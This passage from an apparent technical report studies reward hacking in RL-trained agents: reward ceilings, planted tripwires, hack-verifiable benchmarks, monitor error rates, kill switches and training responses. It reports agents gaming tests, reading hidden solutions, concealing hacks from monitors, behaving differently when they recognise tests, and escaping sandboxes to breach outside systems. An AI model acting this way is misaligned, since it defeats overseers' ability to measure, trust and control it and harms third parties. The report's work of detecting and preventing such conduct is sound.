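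The theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. A proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Because expected reward is an average, random mixtures of good and bad policies fill in every value between them. If the two rewards disagree about how much better one policy is than another, some mixture will reverse their order. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

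A ceiling can even create such a reversal. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 5, 10 and 30, and the reward matches these values except that it is capped at 10. An even chance of 5 or 30 is worth 17.5 on average, but its expected reward under the cap is only 7.5, so the agent prefers a certain 10. The ceiling makes the agent too cautious, which is often acceptable, but it also makes a reward that was perfect without it hackable.

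Under this very strict definition, a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that do not all behave identically. They conclude that engineers should restrict the available policies or limit optimisation, as quantilizers, drift penalties and early stopping are meant to do.

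### Choosing and testing a ceiling

No standard procedure exists, but the evidence supports the following steps.

1. Collect honest attempts that people have checked, and record their raw rewards. Set the ceiling near the top of that range, and keep it fixed during training.
2. Calculate the most that a run can earn. If the agent can add steps, use a total ceiling or pay only for progress.
3. Apply the ceiling to known exploits. Any that still earn as much as honest work require a change to the grader.
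4. Train briefly with several ceilings and with none, and compare the results using a judge or test that plays no part in the reward.
5. Check how many attempts reach the ceiling. If most do, raise it, use smooth saturation or choose harder tasks.
6. Keep recording the raw reward, and inspect attempts that far exceed the ceiling.
7. Repeat the process after any change to the grader or the reward model.

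In the compiler task, the first step would have set the ceiling near 289. If the engineers already knew of the 1,247-point exploit, the third step would have shown that it still earned full marks. If they did not know of it, the sixth step could still have revealed it, because they would have seen a raw score more than four times the best honest one.

Classical engineering uses similar devices. A limiter keeps a signal or command within a fixed range, and a relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank reaches a set level. Unlike the moving clip, the valve has a fixed setting, and an engineer can test the valve before installing it. But excess pressure directly causes a tank to burst, whereas a high reward is only sometimes a sign of harm. A ceiling also misses a hack that earns an ordinary reward, just as a relief valve stays closed when a corroded tank bursts at its normal working pressure.

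A limiter can also cause a hazard by restricting something the system needs. For example, the cruise controller's braking limit can leave it unable to avoid a collision. Similarly, if a reward ceiling is set below the value of good work, the agent has no reason to improve once it reaches the ceiling.

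## Planting tripwires

Reward ceilings do not stop hacks that earn an ordinary reward. An engineer can check whether an agent uses such hacks by planting a vulnerability as a *tripwire* and monitoring it.

### Origins

The idea for tripwires comes from *honeypots* in computer security. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a file of false passwords, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Any access to it therefore suggests an intruder, however the intruder got in.

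The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary of the relevant chapter by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, crossing a tripwire would shut the project down. Behavioural tripwires would detect attempts to escape containment, ability tripwires would detect new or fast-growing skills, and content tripwires would detect suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that developers would test the system without its knowledge and could use "honey pots" to tempt an undesirable AI into revealing itself. Bostrom thought an advanced AI might get around a tripwire, and developers might lose patience with alarms that kept stopping their work. The 2016 proposals applied the idea to reward hacking.

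"Tripwire" has another meaning in AI policy. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses it for abilities that should oblige a developer to act, under commitments of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". One of his candidates is the ability to guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Such thresholds resemble Bostrom's ability tripwires and concern what a model can do. In this report, a tripwire is always a planted flaw, which tests what an agent chooses to do.

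### What a tripwire needs

Suppose an engineer leaves a copy of the correct repair in a folder on the coding agent's machine. Six conditions determine how much the engineer can learn from the agent opening it:

- The flaw is plausible. Developers do leave answers in the wrong folder, but a file named "cheat_here" would give the test away.
- The agent can reach it during ordinary work.
- Honest work can succeed without it. Otherwise the agent has to choose between failing and cheating, which is a different test.
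- The agent has good reason to know that the flaw is off limits. Without that, opening the folder may just be thorough research.
- Using it does no harm. The folder holds no real credentials, and training does not reinforce the behaviour.
- A program detects every use with certainty, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

The conditions can conflict. A clear prohibition removes doubt about whether the agent broke a rule, but it also draws agents' attention to the flaw and changes how often they exploit it. To learn what an agent does by default, an engineer has to leave the prohibition partly implicit, and people will then disagree about what counts as a hack.

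### Hack-verifiable environments

Most studies look for reward hacking afterwards, by having people or language models read transcripts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the hacks in advance so that a program could recognise them. They start from an ordinary environment in which the agent chooses from a set of actions $A_E$. A *wrapper*, a layer of software between the agent and the environment, adds further actions $A_W$, so the agent chooses from

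$$A_{HV} = A_E \cup A_W$$

The designer also supplies a function $h$ for each planted flaw. For an observation $o$ and an action $a$,

$$h(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action uses the flaw} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward does not change. Every action passes through the wrapper, so the program can check each one against the planted flaws, but it cannot detect any others.

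In the experiments, the environments were text games from a collection called TextArena, and the wrapper was a simulated file system that the agent could search, read and write to. It contained four kinds of flaw:

| Planted flaw | What counts as using it | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Logic bug | Exploiting an error in the game's code | 34.8% |
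| Leaked prompt | Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Editable prompt | Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the planted bug completed any short guess with letters from the secret word. Guessing a single letter therefore revealed the other four.

The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. A run consisted of three games in a row with shared memory, and it counted as hacked if the agent used a flaw in any of them. The hack rate averaged 17.2% over all models and flaws, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Small differences between models mean little. Each model had only 25 runs with logic bugs, so one run changes its hack rate on those runs by four percentage points.

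In further experiments with five of the models, hack rates mostly rose as the tasks got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Instructions to follow the rules lowered the rates, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered them further, but not to zero. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference.

Hiding the solution more deeply reduced hacking, which is consistent with the condition on reach. Two of the models, from the Qwen and Kimi families, read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to find it. In a test with ten consecutive games, models often needed several games to discover the hack, but almost always repeated it after using it once.

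The prompts told agents that they had access to the user's files and mentioned no restrictions. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguous on purpose, because real instructions are incomplete too. Some of the recorded hacks may therefore result from curiosity, and a weak model could trigger a logic bug by mistake. The function $h$ shows with certainty what the agent did, but it does not show why the agent did it.

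### The same method in a terminal

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal Bench, which are much closer to the coding agent's work. For each task, a script placed the real solution and tests in a folder named "admin", and a file watcher recorded every read or write. Five agents attempted the tasks without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the percentage of runs in which they used the folder.

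| Agent | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

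(The column headings paraphrase the warnings, which also told the agents to avoid using the flaw.)

For every agent except Gemini, the vaguest warning roughly halved the rate and a specific one brought it close to zero. An engineer cannot name a flaw that nobody has found, so the vague warning is the realistic case. The good results on the right of the table therefore overstate how much a warning would help with accidental flaws.

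The figures for runs without a warning may make the agents' behavior look worse than it was. The researchers say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the published text of the note only describes the folder's contents. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the work without them. The watcher recorded this the same way as a concealed copy.

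An explicit ban leaves less room for doubt, but it still leaves some. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents. It ran the solution script and then considered whether running it counted as reading it.

### Alarms on scores

A simpler alarm, which needs no planted flaw, is to investigate any score higher than a legitimate solution could plausibly achieve, as in the compiler task. A genuine advance will also set off this alarm, and the alarm is useless when the reward is simply 1 for passing.

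The threshold is usually a guess based on earlier attempts. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) could calculate it in *BAITBENCH* because they generated the data themselves. Their agents had to predict one column of a table from 50 others and improve their score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final solution on a hidden set.

In one task, the labels to be predicted were coin flips, so no honest method could expect an accuracy above 50%. With $n$ test rows, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

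$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard deviation is about 11 percentage points for 20 rows and 0.35 points for 20,000. An alarm set three standard deviations above 50% would go off at 84% on the small test set and at 51.1% on the large one. This calculation assumes a single attempt. An agent that tries hundreds of models and submits the best one can exceed the threshold by luck, but its advantage will disappear on new data.

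### The gap between public and hidden scores

The other two BaitBench tasks had a real pattern to learn and an optional shortcut. In one of them, each row belonged to an entity, such as a customer, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set. The value to predict was

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ holds the 50 features, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to entity $e$ that cannot be inferred from the features. The pattern in the features accounts for about 40% of the variance in $y$, the offsets for another 40% and noise for the remaining 20%.

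An honest model learns only the pattern. That leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ standard deviations of $y$. An agent that averages the entity's four training rows also captures the offset. Its error falls to about $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.2/4} = 0.5$. The hidden set contains only new entities, for which there is nothing to look up, so the agent loses this advantage. The check is

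$$\text{gap} = \text{error}_{\text{hidden}} - \text{error}_{\text{public}}$$

The gap should be near zero for the honest model and at least 0.27 for the lookup. An engineer can use the check without knowing which shortcut the agent took. The remaining task's training data contained planted near-copies of the public test rows, which had the same effect.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and had two language models judge the results. The judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with overlapping entities, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. On the two tasks with a real pattern, the median gap, in the units of the predicted value, was 1.005 for runs judged as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, which makes this agreement between the gaps and their verdicts less impressive.

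Half of the runs included a warning that named duplication and entity overlap as invalid and told the agent to discard any result that depended on them. The hack rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, accounted for most of the difference. Agents that hacked both with and without the warning described their method as invalid more often when warned (26.5% of cases against 9.7%), but they submitted it anyway.

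The 54.0% rate is the more worrying of the two because, without the warning, the instructions prohibited using the test labels but did not mention entities, and averaging a customer's past records is sensible if the same customers will return. Even the warned rate depends on a broad definition of hacking, which could include a submission because it did much worse on the hidden data, even if its code contained no deliberate exploit. When people reviewed a small set of mostly difficult runs, each judge agreed with them in 19 of the 25 cases with a clear verdict.

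The lowest hacking rate, 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, is also misleading because more than half of the model's runs contained no logged experiments. Among the runs with logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

### ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made a score alarm work for pass-or-fail tasks. They altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description, and told agents to follow the description. A correct program then fails the tests, so any pass is evidence of cheating.

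GPT-5, a model from 2025, passed 76% of one set of repairs to real software projects that had been altered so that only cheating could pass them, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or created objects that counted as equal to whatever the test expected. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects, letting it hand the task back to a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The condition that honest work can succeed is therefore important, and reporting the problem can count as success.

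*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let agents read and edit the tests for 154 programming problems, nearly all of which had an honest solution. Three commercial coding agents stored answers or tampered with the tests in 0.7–2.1% of runs on the 145 clear problems. They did so in 22–44% of runs on the other nine, whose tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers.

EvilGenie also hid some tests when evaluating the commercial agents. This is the same check as BaitBench's gap, and it made errors in both directions. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of those were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three programs passed every test by relying on a pattern in the tests instead of solving the general problem. The gap works better in BaitBench because its hidden data is built to remove the shortcut, while hidden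 tests drawn from the same collection as the visible ones may share their weaknesses.

### Why the rates differ

Roth and colleagues ran four of their Terminal Bench models on the other two coding benchmarks. The models hacked 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, 23–45% in the Terminal Bench version without a warning, and at most 2% in EvilGenie. Much of the difference must come from the benchmarks, since the models were the same.

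Part of the explanation is whether the task can be done honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ImpossibleBench, which tests whether a model will fabricate a result when no solution exists, from its own tasks, which test whether a model takes a shortcut when it could have done the work.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how cheating is defined. In EvilGenie, Claude Sonnet 4's rate is 4.5% under a strict definition and 25.3% if it includes programs that handle most of the tests without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues also dispute some of ImpossibleBench's results. They argue that an agent that corrects a wrong test may be doing what a user would want, even if its instructions forbid editing tests. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the agent disobeyed. Disobedience is the more relevant measure for an engineer who needs an agent to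 respect limits, but an agent can disobey without trying to obtain an unearned reward.

Agents hacked more on harder tasks in both hack-verifiable benchmarks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. The effort a hack requires may explain why these findings conflict. Opening a leaked answer takes about the same effort however hard the task is, but deceiving the tests of a large software project requires some understanding of the project, so a harder task can make the hack harder too.

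This matters largely because the models that hack most differ from test to test. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four models on Terminal Bench and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. In the text games, its predecessor GLM-5.1 read the opponent's prompt in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. During one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided not to use the planted bug because that would break the rules, but it also investigated where the game stored the secret word.

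An average such as 17.2% is therefore specific to the baits used, and a single tripwire tests for little beyond its own kind of flaw. An engineer needs several tripwires, each resembling a flaw that could plausibly exist in the real system.

### Tripwires for the coding agent

During training, the engineer could add flaws like these to a small, random share of the tasks:

| Planted flaw | Sign that the agent used it |
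|---|---|
| A file with a repair that looks correct but fails the hidden tests | A watcher records access, or an odd constant from the file appears in the agent's code |
| A writable results file that the grader ignores | The file changes |
| A visible test that contradicts the task description | The agent's program passes it |
| Visible tests that always use the same few inputs | The program fails on new inputs |

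The instructions should prohibit reading reference answers, changing results and writing code for particular tests, and should require the agent to report any test that looks wrong. The last row gives weaker evidence than the others, because a program written without cheating can also fail on new inputs.

The planted repair is deliberately wrong, because a correct one would reward copying during training. Terminal Bench's "admin" folder contained the real solution, which is acceptable in an evaluation. Its watcher also started inside the agent's environment, but in training the watcher should run outside the sandbox, like other logging of the agent's actions. The file should be somewhere that a routine search of the project won't open it, or the engineer will get false alarms.

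Instructions alone are unlikely to stop reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on coding tasks with known flaws. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. This is a good reason to monitor actions such as file access instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

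The cruise controller can only choose an acceleration and can't be told what is off limits, so its tripwire would have to be in the simulator. For example, the engineer could make the simulated energy meter read zero during a rare pattern of rapid braking and acceleration, then count how often the network produces that pattern. If the network triggered the tripwire, that would show that training had found one error in the simulator, making it more likely that training had found others.

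### Fault injection and proof testing

Engineers have long created faults on purpose. In *fault injection*, they might freeze a car's radar reading to see whether the car detects the fault. In *proof testing*, they operate a safety device that is normally idle, such as a relief valve, to find failures that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency.

Proof testing gives a useful number. If a valve fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every $T$ hours, repairing any failure they find, the average probability that it will not work when needed is approximately

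$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

For an invented rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, a yearly test gives 4.4% and a monthly test gives about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that the valve behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. That is reasonable because a valve cannot detect a test or gain from passing one. A language model may detect a test, and training can change its behaviour between tests. A valve test also uses the same movement as an emergency, whereas an agent that ignores a leaked answer may still exploit a logic bug. No comparable formula converts an agent's record with tripwires into a probability that it will hack the real grader.

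The older methods do apply directly to the detector, which is ordinary software. Before training and regularly during it, the engineer can run one script that takes every bait and another that completes the task without taking any. Only the first script should set off the alarm, and it should do so every time.

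## Reading a tripwire and responding to it

A tripwire with a working detector either records the agent taking the bait or records nothing. The second result is harder to interpret, because it could come from an honest agent or from one that recognised the bait and avoided it.

### How much silence proves

Suppose the coding agent takes the bait in 5% of runs. Its chance of leaving the bait alone in $n$ independent runs is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% when $n$ is 59. An engineer therefore needs 59 baited runs to have at least a 95% chance of catching the agent at least once, close to the 60 that the rule of three gives.

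An agent that recognises some baits as tests, and avoids those, is harder to catch. Let $p$ be the rate at which it takes baits it does not recognise, and $s$ the share of baits it recognises. The engineer then observes a rate of $p(1-s)$ and needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1 - p(1-s)\right)}$$

With $p$ at 5%, this gives:

| Baits the agent recognises | Rate the engineer observes | Runs needed |
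|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| Half | 2.5% | 119 |
| Four in five | 1% | 299 |
| 19 in 20 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

Suppose the engineer starts by giving a 10% probability that the agent is of this kind and a 90% probability that it never hacks. After 59 silent runs, the 10% should fall to about 0.5% if the agent can't recognise baits, but only to about 6% if it recognises four in five. If it recognises all of them, the probability should stay at 10%. The engineer therefore needs an estimate of $s$ from a source other than the tripwire.

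If one training task in 100 contains a bait, 59 baited runs take about 5,900 attempts. The agent changes with every update along the way, so the runs don't all test the same model. An engineer can avoid this by saving a copy of the model and running the baits on that copy. The runs during training may also not be independent, because algorithms such as GRPO make several attempts at each task.

### How often models recognise tests

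Researchers usually estimate how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it writes in its reasoning that it may be in one. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the models often wrote that they were probably in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

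Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on November 3, 2026. They compared six OpenAI models' responses in a test of whether a model respects warnings with responses in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones. If the coding agent recognised baits at the rates measured in the test cases and avoided every bait it recognised, an engineer would need between 138 and 367 runs to catch it.

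Counting a model's written remarks about being tested may miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. All six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose may explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the result suggests that a tripwire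 can overstate misbehaviour as well as miss it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help to compare models even if it gives the wrong rate for each one.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. If other models develop in the same way, an untriggered tripwire is weaker evidence of safety late in training than early on, because the agent may leave a bait alone only when it thinks the grader would object to taking it.

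### False alarms

A file watcher rarely raises a false alarm because it records actual file events. Many hacks leave no such record, and the language models that check transcripts for these hacks make mistakes.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 runs, of which 1% contain a hack. It detects 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. Of the 100 hacks it catches 95, and of the 9,900 honest runs it flags 198. The chance that an alert is correct is

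$$\frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 32\%$$

About two in three alerts are false, even though the judge is right about nearly every run. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common hacking is. With the same judge, it is about 5% if one run in 1,000 contains a hack and 84% if one in ten does. Engineers will therefore see mostly false alarms early in training, when hacks are rare, and may have learned to ignore the alerts by the time most of them are correct.

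The usual remedy is to review alerts in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes such a system. Small classifiers monitor a model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious, which produces some false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs events in the remaining cases. If a second reviewer in the example had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 90 true alerts and 4 false ones would remain. Two reviewers that read the same transcript will probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

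OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review. In the example, the judge missed five hacks, and a 5% sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. If the judge had missed 50, the chance would be 92%. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal a large gap in a monitor but often miss a small one.

Someone still has to decide what to do before the review is complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for the most serious alerts, which concern critical security boundaries, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is reasonable even when most alerts are false. If 32% are real, a pause is worthwhile on average when the harm it would prevent is more than about three times the harm it would cause.

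### Stopping safely

Engineers should plan their response before the first run, because an alarm leaves little time for it. A workable order is:

1. Stop the agent from acting, by a mechanism that it cannot influence.
2. Preserve the records, including the transcript, the outside logs, the rewards, the sandbox and a copy of the model. A training system that deletes each sandbox when a run ends would destroy evidence.
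3. Bring whatever the agent was controlling into a safe state.
4. Find the cause, which may be the agent, an unclear instruction or a faulty detector.
5. Search earlier runs and other environments for the same behaviour.
6. Decide whether to restart, using conditions that the team set in advance.

The first and third steps coincide if the process becomes harmless without control. When someone cuts the power, a boiler cools and an electric saw stops. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, so stopping it mainly causes a delay.

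A moving car keeps its speed when its controller loses power. If that happens while the car in front is braking at 3 metres per second squared, a 30-metre gap closes in about 4.5 seconds. An aircraft has to stay under control until it lands, and a chemical reactor may need power for its cooling pumps. In these cases the engineer has to transfer control from the network to something else that keeps the process safe, such as a backup controller.

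Whether a coding agent can be halted safely depends on what it is doing. Halting it in a sandbox does no harm. If it is halfway through converting a company's live database, halting it could leave the data unusable, and reaching a safe state would require finishing or reversing the conversion.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to take most of these steps in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to build new tests.

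In the same month, the agents that left their test environment to look for answers also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by halting the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

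Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes another incident that followed on September 20. An agent in training had a search task and access only to a stored copy of the web. It guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, which encouraged it to cheat by downloading the benchmark's files and looking for the answer in them. When that search was inconclusive, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot.

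The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Carlucci and colleagues had warned of this kind of delay between an alert and a stop.

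OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI had kept some network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company searched for similar gaps, its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. The company patched its software and tightened its network rules, and training resumed on October 1. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that a wider review of past activity led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research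 reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so the company's own search had not found everything.

Under the later policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break the containment.

### Halting a job within 35 seconds

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI announced in November 2026. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After an order to stop the job, Control Room refuses its further requests. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the volume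 of requests.

OpenAI put the check where models produce their output because the code for individual jobs is scattered and changes often. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output, which is a sensible fail-safe state for research but not for a car.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. A faster halt would not have shortened any time people spent in September deciding whether to stop the run. The system cuts off the model but not the job, so programs that are already running may continue. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

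OpenAI tested its newer monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying old incidents is a good minimum test, but OpenAI's engineers already knew about this incident when they expanded the monitors, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar incidents.

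### What to do with caught runs

The engineer also has to decide how training should treat the runs that set off an alarm. Discarding them removes the reward for detected hacks but not for undetected ones. Penalizing them makes a detected hack score worse than a failure without hacking.

Shen's condition for the size of a penalty λ assumed perfect detection. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, the condition becomes

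$$\lambda > \frac{V_s - V_c}{d - f}$$

where $V_s$ is now the average reward for hacking and $V_c$ the average for honest work, both before penalties.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide realistic numbers in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flaw in the grader. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a hack earned 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earned about 1.55 on average if all the code compiled, or 1.95 less than a hack. If a monitor correctly classifies 90% of hacks and 90% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 1.95/0.8, or about 2.4, to make hacking score lower on average than honest attempts. If both rates are 70%, it has to exceed about 4.9.

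This calculation assumes that the monitor stays equally accurate throughout training, but penalising detected hacks can teach a model to conceal them. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, most runs with an ordinary monitor and a penalty still ended in reward hacking. Artificial monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors' mistakes followed patterns. Engineers therefore can't choose a monitor solely by its accuracy on a fixed test set.

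Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the risk of evasion. With the strongest version, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. When the monitor was a classifier reading the model's internal activity, discarding flagged attempts prevented training from undermining it, but hacks that the classifier had never been able to recognise still spread. With a language model as the judge, discarding had no advantage.

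Even without monitoring, hacking took over less often when the problems were easier. It took over in every run on hard problems, of which the model could solve 20% at the start, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. Based on the inequality above, this may be because easier problems raise $V_c$ and leave less to gain from cheating.

In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, Wong and colleagues combined easier tasks and more sensitive monitors with either a stronger judge or discarding. Some combinations brought hacking down to its level before training, but others barely reduced it. The researchers stress that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully. They tested only one small model, and a larger one might evade monitors more skilfully.

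Fixing the environment removes the reward for a hack that the engineer understands, but the model keeps what it has already learned. To undo that, the engineer can roll the model back to a copy saved before the hack spread. If the odds of a hack grow by half with each round, as in the earlier invented example, and the engineer measures a rate of 5% with the tripwires, going back ten rounds reduces the rate to about 0.09%. If nothing else changes, the rate will return to 5% after ten more rounds, so the engineer also needs to make a repair. OpenAI's decision in September to abandon the model was a stricter version of the same response.

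Whichever option the engineer chooses, some baits should never affect training. An agent penalised during training for taking one set of baits may avoid those but still exploit other flaws, and the engineer can detect this only with a separate set.

### Confining a hack to removable parameters

A monitor can also guide training without changing the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two groups of new parameters to a model, one to keep and one to remove. Attempts normally update both groups, but those the monitor flags update only the removable group, which the researchers delete after training. Because flagging an attempt doesn't change its reward, the model earns no extra reward by avoiding detection.

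A test on Qwen3-8B used arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of hack and a monitor that could detect only one. With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable hack but used another on about 26% of attempts. By then the monitor raised no alerts, so an engineer who relied on it would have concluded that the model was honest.

With gradient routing, the model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the removable parameters, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model's puzzle solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted the same parameters from a model trained without routing, hacking remained at about 22%.

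The results are promising, particularly because the method also prevented hacks that the monitor could not see. However, the main experiment relied on a separate set of programming tasks that the model could not hack, which kept the remaining parameters working well on their own. An engineer may not have a comparable set for every task. The largest model trained this way by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, although a related test used a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded attempts.

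### Predicting when hacking will take over

An engineer who knew roughly when hacking would spread could check more often around that time, or choose a training plan that delays it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the first step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks. Their simulator does not model the network. For each task it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, and updates them after every step. In simplified form, the update is

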